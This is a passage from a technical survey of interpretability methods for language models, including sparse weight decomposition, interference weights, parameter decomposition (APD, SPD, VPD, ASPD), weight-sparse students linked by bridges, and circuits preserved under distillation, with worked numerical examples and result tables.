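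Fixing the zeros only partly limits how much refitting can change the network. Training cannot add edges, but it can change any remaining value, including its sign, so a unit with the same edges can end up doing something else. Before refitting, every factored matrix approximates a particular matrix in GPT-2, which is a direct reason to treat the result as a description of GPT-2, though a poor one. Refitting makes the network predict text much better but weakens that reason.

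If the factors were trained to match GPT-2's own output probabilities, as Senthil Kumar does when healing a pruned circuit, training would no longer reward them for improving on GPT-2. Giving a dense GPT-2 the same extra training would show how much of the gain comes from the new text.

### Connections between units in different layers

Sparse factors give each unit fewer edges of its own, but a unit also affects units in later layers through the residual stream. The strength of this direct connection, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the earlier unit's write vector and the later unit's read vector.

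With SWD's settings for GPT-2, an MLP unit that writes to the residual stream has edges to an average of 192 of the stream's 768 entries, as does one that reads from it. If the positions were random, a writing unit and a reading unit would share about 48 entries, so nearly every such pair would have a nonzero virtual weight, even if the two units were unrelated.

Interference weights are useless or harmful virtual weights that arise because features share a small space. For example, three features might each need to connect to their own output through a stream with only two dimensions. The best symmetrical arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart, which gives each feature a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the other two. No arrangement can make all six unwanted weights zero while keeping the three wanted ones, because the matrix of virtual weights would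 then have three independent rows, and a two-dimensional stream allows at most two.

### Measuring interference in a trained transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures this effect in a real but very small transformer. The Anthropic researchers first trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP. They then calculated the virtual weights that connect tokens, positions and features to one another and to the output, including those that pass through attention. For each token, they added back the transcoder's error, so the rewritten network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

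They gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight, in terms of KL divergence. For a weight w leading to output token j, it is

½ · w² · average of s² p_j(1 − p_j)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p_j is the probability of token j. Suppose two weights have a source that is on, with s = 1, for one token in a thousand. A weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0000002. A weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.0001, roughly 500 times as much. This is why the largest weights are often not the ones that matter.

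Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. For a weight leading to an output token, the change in loss on one prediction is

ln[1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))] + sw, with the last term included only if j is the right answer

The logarithm is negative when w is positive and the source is on, so removing the weight lowers the loss unless token j is correct. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful because "utions" is never the correct token there. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", so other parts of the network almost always outweigh it.

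Large weights can also mislead by cancelling out. One feature is active at line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The direct input from each position almost exactly offsets the input that arrives through attention, so their total is nearly constant. The most effective weights are the strong negative ones from spaces and a weak positive one from line breaks. Because of the negative weights, more attention input is needed to activate the feature at a space, so the same attention input activates it strongly at a line break but weakly or not at all at a space.

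Of the 1,111 sampled weights, the most effective were all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so a threshold for effectiveness cannot by itself remove all the interference.

### How many weights can go

The researchers removed virtual weights from the least effective upwards and measured the loss on new text. The unpruned network's loss was 3.38.

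| Weights removed | Weights left | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |
| 99% | 3.3 million | Severe damage |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. But even after the 85% cut, the network had about 17 times as many weights as the original, which had 2.9 million parameters. It no longer worked well when cut to about the original size.

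A better ranking would probably not change this much. The researchers used a billion tokens to measure helpfulness directly for 7,765 randomly chosen weights, and 47.6% had a positive average, which implies about 158 million helpful weights in the whole network. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of their sign, but tens of percent of the sampled weights have a clearly positive average.

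Most of the helpful weights contribute very little. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of all the virtual weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6%, about 45 million, account for 99%. Even the smaller set is nearly three times the size of the original network. The estimates are calculated by adding up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing millions together could have a different effect.

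Pruning interference could make a network easier to read, but it also changes which network is being described. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is a mistake, but it does slightly affect the original transformer's predictions. Removing it brings the pruned network closer to what training was meant to produce and further from what the original does. Someone studying the original's errors would need to keep the harmful weights. An engineer also can't simply delete one from the original, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that millions of others share.

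The researchers suspect that the network stays dense more because of the units they chose than because of how they rank weights. Some of the transcoder's features are still polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too. Tokens may also be the wrong units for describing some rules. If the network had learned that a word ending usually comes before the start of a new word, that rule would appear as thousands of weights between individual tokens, but as a single weight between two groups of tokens.

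## Splitting weights into components used only on some inputs

Sparse Weight Decomposition gives each unit few connections, but every unit in the layer runs on every input. Parameter decomposition looks for a different kind of sparsity. Its components can have dense weights, as long as only a few of them matter on any one input. The current form of the method writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

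where each u_c v_cᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of entry i of u_c and entry j of v_c. Given an input vector x, component c calculates the number v_c · x and adds that multiple of u_c to the output, so v_c is its read direction and u_c its write direction. The remainder Δ is whatever the components leave out. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

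Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but removing them should not change the network's output on text about something else.

### A case with known components

Braun and colleagues first tried the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One of these squeezes a list of features x into a shorter vector and then recovers them, by calculating ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Suppose it has three features, only two hidden numbers and b = 0, and W stores the features in directions 120 degrees apart:

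| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hidden number 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

A successful decomposition has three components, one for each column. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0). The network then computes 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Scaling the second and third components by any amounts between 0 and 1 changes how negative those values are, but not the output. An input with only one feature present therefore needs only one component.

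Singular value decomposition can split the same matrix into its two rows. This gives one fewer component in total, but features 2 and 3 would each need both components. In a trained version of this network, Braun and colleagues' method recovered one component per feature, with a small error.

### From attribution to random ablation

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), makes each component a complete set of weights for the whole network. Training minimises three losses:

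- Faithfulness: the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. Without this loss, the components could describe some other network that gives the same outputs.
- Minimality: the difference between the network's output and the output of the k components with the highest attributions on that input. This loss prevents a decomposition in which every input needs every component.
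- Simplicity: a penalty on the singular values of each active component's matrices, which favours components that use few directions and few layers. Otherwise a single component could contain the entire network.

Even then, the chosen components can sometimes produce the right output by a different computation, so Braun and colleagues also matched the network's hidden activations in some experiments.

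APD has three practical problems. A thousand components take up a thousand times as much memory as the network. The researcher has to choose k, the expected number of active components, without knowing how many mechanisms the network uses, and APD finds the right components only in a narrow range of settings. The gradient-based attributions are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

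*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three. Its method, SPD, writes each component as u_c v_cᵀ, so a component of a 768 × 3,072 matrix has 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Instead of using attributions, SPD defines a component's causal importance on an input by how much ablating it changes the output. A small neural network predicts this importance, g, which is between 0 and 1. On each training step, SPD uses g and a random number r to set every component's strength, as in random-subset ablation, and compares the resulting output with the original network's output.

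This comparison alone could be satisfied trivially by setting g to 1 for every component on every input, so that nothing is ever ablated. SPD therefore adds a penalty on the sum of |g|^p over all components, so g should stay high only where ablation would increase the comparison loss. Randomly scaling every component at once makes training noisy, so SPD also includes a version of the comparison that scales the components of one layer at a time.

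SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks used to test APD and in two harder ones that APD could barely handle. Unlike APD's components, each SPD component belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers appears as several components, which a researcher must group afterwards. The right groups were obvious in the toy networks.

### Why every combination has to work

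An easier test would turn off all the unimportant components together and check only that the output is preserved, but a decomposition could pass it without describing anything in the network.

Suppose part of a layer copies a two-dimensional signal unchanged, and the training inputs point in three directions, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Two components are enough to copy any such signal. A spurious decomposition could instead use three, each copying only the part of the signal along one of these directions. Each training input would then need only one component, and the output would be correct if the other two were fully off. The three components add up to 1.5 times the true matrix, but Δ could absorb the excess.

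The trick fails if an unimportant component can be turned on. For the input (1, 0), turning on the 60-degree component as well changes the output to (1.25, 0.43), which is too long and points in the wrong direction. Sampling r at random quickly reveals this error. The same argument rules out the extreme case, a lookup table with one made-up component for every training example.

The stricter rule also makes it possible to combine separate explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, a network containing both sets should handle both inputs. Under the looser rule, adding the second set could invalidate the first explanation.

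### Adversarial ablation

The next method, VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds adversarial ablation to the training. It has five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output, with random r | Components that work only when the others are fully off |
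| Adversarial reconstruction | The same, with r chosen to do the most damage | Rare harmful combinations that random draws miss |
| Importance minimality | The sum of \|g\|^p | Calling every component important |
| Frequency minimality | Importance, weighted more heavily for components that matter often | Two unrelated jobs sharing one component |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of Δ | Hiding part of the computation in Δ |

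The frequency-minimality penalty addresses a fault found in some decompositions, where a component could do one job when v_c · x was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. If a component is fully important at f positions in a batch of text, the new penalty is proportional to f · log₂(1 + f). A component that does two jobs, at 100 positions each, has a penalty of about 1,530 units, while two separate components have a total penalty of about 1,332. The ordinary importance penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not favor separating the jobs.

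VPD also needs a much larger predictor of causal importance. SPD predicted each component's importance from that component's own activation, whereas VPD uses an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the network's activations in every layer and at every position, including later ones. Calculated from the published dimensions, the predictor's transformer layers have about 400 million weights, compared with about 28 million in the network under study, excluding embeddings. The predictor does none of the network's computation, but explaining why a component matters on one input and not on another may require examining the predictor.

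### Components of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components. Only 9,972 of these stayed in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text.

The table shows how well different versions of the decomposed network predicted new text. The last column gives the point in training at which the original network had the same loss.

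| Components switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components together describe the weights well, but the few selected for each input leave out some useful computation. Keeping only those with importance above zero raises perplexity by about 26%. The loss is lower when the supposedly unimportant components are partly on, so they must contribute to performance. Adversarial ablation gives much worse results, as reported earlier.

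The number of components VPD uses depends little on how many the researchers allow. When they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available components, each run used 6,500 to 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that the size of a VPD decomposition reflects something about the network, although the runs may have found different components.

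Many components have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one query component responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems". It interacts with two key components, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", and together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The query component is usually active on the verb in "she is" too, but its causal importance there is usually zero because neither key component responds to "she".

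Another pair of components in the same layer directs attention to recent tokens. Ablating the pair's query component greatly reduced this attention in every head where it was strong. In this network, the behaviour belongs to components that span several heads, whereas researchers often study a "previous-token head" as a single unit.

### Small circuits under a stricter test

The components also provide a way to check circuits found by learning a mask. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues used three ablation rules to search for the components responsible for this prediction.

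| Rule used in the search | Components | Probability, circuit alone | Probability, adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else off | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Everything else at random strengths | 14 | Not given | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial strengths | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-component circuit has two paths and is easy to interpret. One path carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects a verb that a pronoun may follow. These components are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that circuits from ordinary mask searches are probably incomplete in the same way.

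The adversarial score doesn't prove this by itself, since the test may be too strict, but a second example gives more direct evidence. On the text "< u , v", the network predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, which falls to 0.015 when the second layer's attention components are ablated at "v". Removing the same components from a 158-component circuit for this prediction, with everything outside the circuit turned off, leaves the probability at about 1. Under the usual ablation rule, they would therefore seem unnecessary, even though the intact network depends on them.

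Larger circuits are also incomplete explanations. When run alone, the 150-component circuit is much more confident than the original network, and the researchers traced only its main paths. The links between components are gradient attributions, which measure how strongly one component affects another on a particular input but do not give the function that connects them.

### Editing a component

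If a component performs one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o". The network then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared this edit with low-rank adapters trained to do the same thing. Compared with the edit, adapters trained on 10 examples did less damage to text near the emoticons but more to other text. Adapters trained on 947 examples did less damage to both. The researchers had picked an easy case, in which a few components dealt only with emoticons. The edit shows that a component can be used to control the network's behaviour, but training an adapter was more precise when there was enough data.

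### Settings and larger models

The results depend on many settings. In SPD, for example, setting the importance penalty too high split mechanisms into spurious pieces. The researchers later found that most of this splitting disappeared when they kept the masks from going slightly negative.

In an independent comparison, Yan and colleagues used VPD to replace one MLP matrix in GPT-2. With its original objective, VPD never got close enough to the dense model's loss to qualify for their circuit tests, even after 1.64 billion tokens of training. An adapted version did qualify, with components trained to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of the model's final predictions.

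Their limit of 0.001 was strict, since Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition added 0.01 to the loss of their smaller model even with every component on. Average loss also doesn't measure whether a decomposition survives ablation in any combination, which is the main purpose of VPD. Still, the contrast between the two objectives suggests that the final predictions reveal little about what a single matrix in the middle of a network does.

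### Tying components to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use both a local objective and the network's activations to guide the decomposition. Their method, ASPD, trains an encoder that describes each residual-stream vector using a few active features, about 32 on average. Each feature has its own component u_c v_cᵀ, which is on exactly when the feature is active.

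ASPD has two main losses. The first is the error in reproducing the matrix's output from the components that are on, which trains them to preserve the layer's function. The second is the error in reconstructing the residual stream from the features, which keeps the switches from being arbitrary codes unrelated to what the network represents. The encoder keeps only the strongest features, so ASPD needs no separate sparsity penalty.

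Cao and colleagues tested it on one matrix in each of three models. In the first test, a language model saw four examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. In the second, they deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature identified by a separate sparse autoencoder. They measured how concentrated the change was on that feature, compared with deleting the same number of components at random.

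| Method | Odd one out: GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B | Editing, times random: GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with a local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

VPD's components were close to meaningless in the two larger models, and adding a local loss helped only a little. So most of ASPD's advantage must come from something else, probably the way the features control the components. Transcoders control their components in a similar way and did about as well in several of the tests. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, in which the same vector determines both when a component is on and what it reads.

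They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2, taking the query, key and value matrices separately, into 442,368 components. On the indirect object identification task, they found components that match the known roles of several heads. Deleting one pair of query and key components from a subject-inhibition head's weights greatly weakened the attention pattern the head uses for this task. These components give a more detailed account than a list of heads, but the researchers knew which roles to look for, and some components were broader than expected. One responded to any token after a name instead of only the token after a particular name.

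ASPD achieves this by dropping VPD's two strictest requirements. Its components don't have to add up to W, and unimportant components don't have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements to a transcoder and generally got worse results. The successful deletions show that many ASPD components overlap with real structure in the weights. But components could also satisfy the training objective by reproducing a matrix's usual outputs without being parts of the matrix, much as a transcoder can.

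### What the designer still chooses

VPD has the strictest standard of faithfulness among these conversions. A pruned circuit only has to work in one ablated network, and a factored matrix only has to give nearly the same output as the original. The components of a VPD decomposition, together with Δ, must add up exactly to the original weights. The decomposition must also keep the original output on every input, whatever strengths the unimportant components are given. No decomposition of a real language model has fully met this standard.

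A decomposition would still depend on its designer's choices. Since an unrestricted adversarial search is probably too strict, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might want to perform. This rule is sensible for editing a network, but two people who plan different ablations could accept different decompositions.

The designer also chooses how much accuracy to give up for fewer components. A component that slightly improves the output counts as important only if the penalty is weak, and g usually has to be close to 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues propose predicting the level of detail at which each component becomes necessary, so that one decomposition could give both short and long explanations.

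To group components into larger mechanisms, VPD merges those that tend to matter at the same positions. The size of the groups depends on a setting that the researchers chose without careful tuning. This method misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as an attention query at one word and the matching key at an earlier one.

The hardest choice is how to define a simple component. VPD favours components that have one read direction and one write direction and that matter on few inputs. But a component described by few weights can still be part of a complicated computation, because its output passes through the network's nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues regard their penalties as stand-ins for a general measure of computational simplicity, which nobody has yet found.

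## Training a weight-sparse student alongside the dense network

Pruning, fine-tuning, factoring and decomposition all start from the original network's weights. Gao and colleagues instead train a second network, the student, to have very few connections, and link it to the dense network through learned maps called bridges. Such a student can be much easier to understand than anything extracted directly from a dense network. Whether studying it helps explain the dense network depends on how closely the bridges link the two.

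### Weight-sparse training

After every training step, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix, using the same fraction for every matrix, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 keeps two of them, it becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The next step still updates all four positions, so a zeroed weight can return, but only if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of the smallest weight that would otherwise survive.

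This makes it hard to correct an early mistake about which connections to keep, which is probably one reason a gradual start helps. The network begins fully dense, and the fraction of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The gradual start helps only if the learning rate rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. The program is also designed to leave every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron with too few connections may stop responding to anything.

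Two other choices affect how readable the result is. Gao and colleagues kept only the largest quarter of the activations nonzero at each point where the network reads, processes or writes information. This limit made the circuits smaller for a given loss, but a stricter one made the trade-off between size and loss worse again. They also added one dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token using only the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

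Most of their models had eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries, and all were trained only on Python code. To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and used their mask search to find the smallest circuit for each task. The roughly sixteenfold gap in edges between the sparse and dense models' circuits held at every level of task performance they required.

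Some of that gap arises because the comparison counts edges rather than nodes. If ten nodes all feed another ten, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model has only the few that training kept. The sixteenfold difference therefore doesn't mean that the sparse model needs one-sixteenth as many nodes. But the number of edges matters a great deal to a person tracing a computation by hand.

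Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the most capable version of a student isn't necessarily the easiest to study.

### How one circuit closes a string

The clearest example is the string-closing circuit, with its 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and likewise for single quotes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit in four steps, and Gao and colleagues identify the parts involved:

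1. The opening token is a bracket followed by a quote. Its embedding records a double quote in one entry of the residual stream and a single quote in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP turn this record into two new signals. Entry 985 is positive for either kind of quote. Entry 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. Much later, one attention head uses entry 985 as its key and entry 460 as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the sign of entry 460 from there.
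4. The head writes the result to entry 83, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

In the attention step, suppose the query and key give the opening quote a score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. Softmax then gives the quote a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%. If entry 460 contributes +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for any other token, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95, so the tokens inside the string have little effect.

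The explanation holds up fairly well outside the task. In ordinary code, the signal in entry 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, although Gao and colleagues chose this node because it was unusually clean. They also replaced the head's query with a constant throughout the pretraining text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is a good approximation, but the query does seem to vary usefully on some text outside the task.

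The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses. A researcher might find such a circuit just by following the edges. That would be harder with the circuit for nested lists, whose six main channels have 283 edges. Even in a sparse network, a researcher usually has to know which task to look for.

### Describing one weight at a time

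If a sparse network is readable throughout, a person should be able to describe the roles of its individual weights without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by ablating single MLP weights. For each weight, they recorded where in a text removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify those places from the nearby tokens.

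They tested each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function applied, and then by removing it only where the function applied. Suppose removing a weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the function applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, those places account for 80% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, the other places account for 10%. A function passed if the places where it applied accounted for at least 75% of the effect and the other places for at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which ruled out functions that were nearly always true.

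| Model | Weights that are nonzero | Described successfully on new text | Described reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | About 1% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | About 2% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | Nearly all | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | Nearly all | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are shares of the nonzero weights. The abstract gives the successful share in sparse models as 12 to 31%, while the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, which is consistent with the table. The stricter measure in the last column is more useful because many descriptions of dense weights passed on one sample of text but failed on others.

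The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. A nonzero weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a reliable description as one in the dense model. But the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so these rates imply that it contains more describable weights in total, along with far more that lack a reliable description.

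One successful description in the Python model covers a weight that matters only at the words "import" and "from". Another example is a neuron that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, several of which deal with numbers of a particular length. But each description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does there. The functions also rarely used tokens more than two or three positions away, and none could express a condition such as "inside an open string", so the method may miss weights whose role depends on the wider context. The choice of language model changed the success rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order.

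### What distillation preserves

None of this shows how any particular dense network works. Some signs suggest that separately trained sparse and dense models behave alike. Gao and colleagues found that the same tokens tend to be hard for both, about as consistently as for two dense models with different random starting weights. The mistakes on very long lists that they had predicted from the sparse model's nesting circuit also appeared in dense models of similar ability, but two different mechanisms could easily share a weakness like that.

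An obvious way to get a closer match is distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities. The best-studied example is DistilGPT-2, a dense six-layer student distilled from the 12-layer GPT-2. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared how the two models continue a sequence of numbers scattered through unrelated words. It found three attention heads in the student that do much the same work as heads in the teacher. The table shows how much of the logit difference ablating one of these heads removed in each model.

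| What the head does | Head in GPT-2 | Lost | Head in DistilGPT-2 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Finds the latest number, to work out the next | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student had also merged and dropped parts. One of its MLPs resembled two of the teacher's, and it had no clear counterpart to a teacher MLP that pushed towards repeating the last number. It also depended more heavily on each remaining head than the teacher did. In two other teacher-student pairs, one based on BERT and one on Llama, ablating a component hurt the student about 2.7 times as much as the teacher on average. Some of this is expected, because a smaller network spreads its computation over fewer components.

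*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) found much less consistency between tasks. When completing a date range with a later year, DistilGPT-2 was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-2 94.0%. DistilGPT-2's head 1 in layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as GPT-2's head 1 in layer 9, which compares the years. On indirect object identification, accuracy fell from 94.8% in GPT-2 to 35.2% in DistilGPT-2, which is well below chance, so the student was systematically choosing the wrong name. None of its heads attended selectively to the right name as GPT-2's name-mover heads do.

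The surviving comparison head may have been in the student from the start, which is a simpler explanation than Faumi and Sumanathilaka's, that the student moved it to an earlier layer. DistilGPT-2's training began with weights copied from every other layer of GPT-2. In all three rows of the table, the matching heads have the same number within their layers, and the layers line up as they would if GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9 had become the student's layers 2, 3 and 4. The heads are therefore probably copies, and their survival is weak evidence that learning from outputs can recreate a mechanism. If layer 9 was among those copied, the student also began with two of GPT-2's name-mover heads and lost their function during training.

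Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score for teacher and student. They match every teacher component with the most similar component of the same type in the student, then average

similarity × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

over all the pairs, where I_T and I_S are the two components' importance for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. DistilGPT-2 scored 0.945 on the number task. But it scored 0.918 on indirect object identification too, which it cannot do. Two components that are both irrelevant to a task count as agreeing perfectly about importance, and most components are irrelevant to any one task. A high score is therefore compatible with the loss of the entire mechanism.

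DistilGPT-2's perplexity is about 50% higher than GPT-2's, so it does not closely match even GPT-2's outputs. A better student might preserve more of GPT-2. But in Gao and colleagues' method, a weight-sparse student does not start from copied layers, so training it only to match GPT-2's outputs would do little to make it compute them the way GPT-2 does.

### Bridges between the two networks

Bridges add a requirement to match the dense network on the inside. Gao and colleagues place one before every attention block and every MLP. A transformer with four layers has four of each, so it has eight such places. Each bridge has two parts:

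- An encoder turns the dense network's residual stream into an estimate of the student's. It multiplies by a matrix and then keeps only the largest entries.
- A decoder turns the student's residual stream into an estimate of the dense network's, using only a matrix.

A bridge is much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its features make up the student's residual stream, so the student has to be able to compute with them.

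Write d_i for the dense network's residual stream just before block i and s_i for the student's, with f_i as the encoder and g_i as the decoder. Let y be the dense network's output. S_i stands for running the student from block i to the end, and D_i for doing the same with the dense network. Training adds three losses to the student's ordinary cross-entropy on next tokens:

Reconstruction: Σ_i [NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i)]

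Dense to student: Σ_i KL(y, S_i(f_i(d_i)))

Student to dense: Σ_i KL(y, D_i(g_i(s_i)))

NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target. The last two losses come from hybrid runs. In the first, the dense network processes the text up to block i, the encoder translates the result, and the student runs the remaining blocks. In the second, the student runs first and the dense network finishes. In both cases, the final prediction should match the dense network's own.

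The reconstruction loss alone could let the decoder drop a small but important feature. Suppose the dense vector has a squared length of 100 and the type of quotation mark accounts for 1 of that. A decoder that dropped the quote type entirely would have a relative squared error of only 0.01, but the hybrid run could no longer predict which quotation mark closes the string, so its KL divergence would be large. With hybrid runs alone, the student could learn one internal code for its own activations and another for translated ones. The reconstruction loss discourages this by pushing the two to agree.

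Ideally, training would include every possible mixture of dense and sparse blocks, which for eight blocks means 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues use only the 16 that switch once from one network to the other, in either direction.

These losses compare the networks only at the boundaries between blocks. If both streams carry the same information before and after an MLP, the student's MLP must have roughly the same overall effect as the dense one on the training text. But it can produce that effect differently, for example by using two neurons where the dense MLP might combine hundreds of overlapping ones. This freedom makes a readable student possible, but it also means that a circuit inside a block of the student is a hypothesis about the dense network. The ordinary cross-entropy loss also pulls the student away from the dense network, because it rewards the student for being right where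 the dense network is wrong.

### Steering the dense network through its student

Gao and colleagues tested the connection by changing one entry in the student and translating the change into the dense network. They first ran the student on two versions of a prompt and recorded the chosen entry's value at every token, a_t in the version shown to the dense network and a′_t in the alternative. They then added

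α · r · (a′_t − a_t) · w

to the dense network's activations at token t. Here w is the list of decoder weights from that entry to the dense stream, and α sets the strength from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). The factor r corrects for scale, because the bridges work on the residual stream before normalisation, while the edits apply after it.

If the entry is +2 at a double quote and −2 at a single quote, the difference is −4. At half strength, with r = 1, the edit adds −2w at that token. Because the decoder is linear, changing a given entry of the student always moves the dense network's activations along the same line.

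The first test used a four-layer dense network and a four-layer student whose string-closing circuit resembled the one described above. Gao and colleagues picked an entry that recorded the quote type just before the last attention block. They gave the dense network a double-quoted string and shifted this entry towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense network's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

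In the second test, the networks had to follow "while True" with a colon and "return True" with a new line. A second student of the same dense network had an entry, just before the last MLP, that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should all end in a colon. When the prompt ended in "return True", shifting this entry towards its value for "while True" made the dense network more likely to predict a colon. The effect was weaker than for quotes, and Gao and colleagues interpret it as a partial edit of what the dense network represents about the line.

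The edits show that each direction found through a student affects the dense network's choice in the expected way. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction, because a decoder could reproduce information that the dense network carries but never uses. The tests don't show that the dense network calculates the quote type with two neurons, or that a single head reads it. The researchers chose both entries by hand, and both came from the last layer of a four-layer network, where much of the computation is already done.

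It would help to compare these edits with edits along a direction taken from the dense network alone, such as the average difference between its activations on single-quoted and double-quoted strings. If those edits worked equally well, the student would have provided a readable label for something simpler methods could already find. To test the circuit as well as the label, a researcher could change an earlier step in the student, predict how the later entry should respond, and check for the same response in the dense network.

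### The cost, and a narrower student

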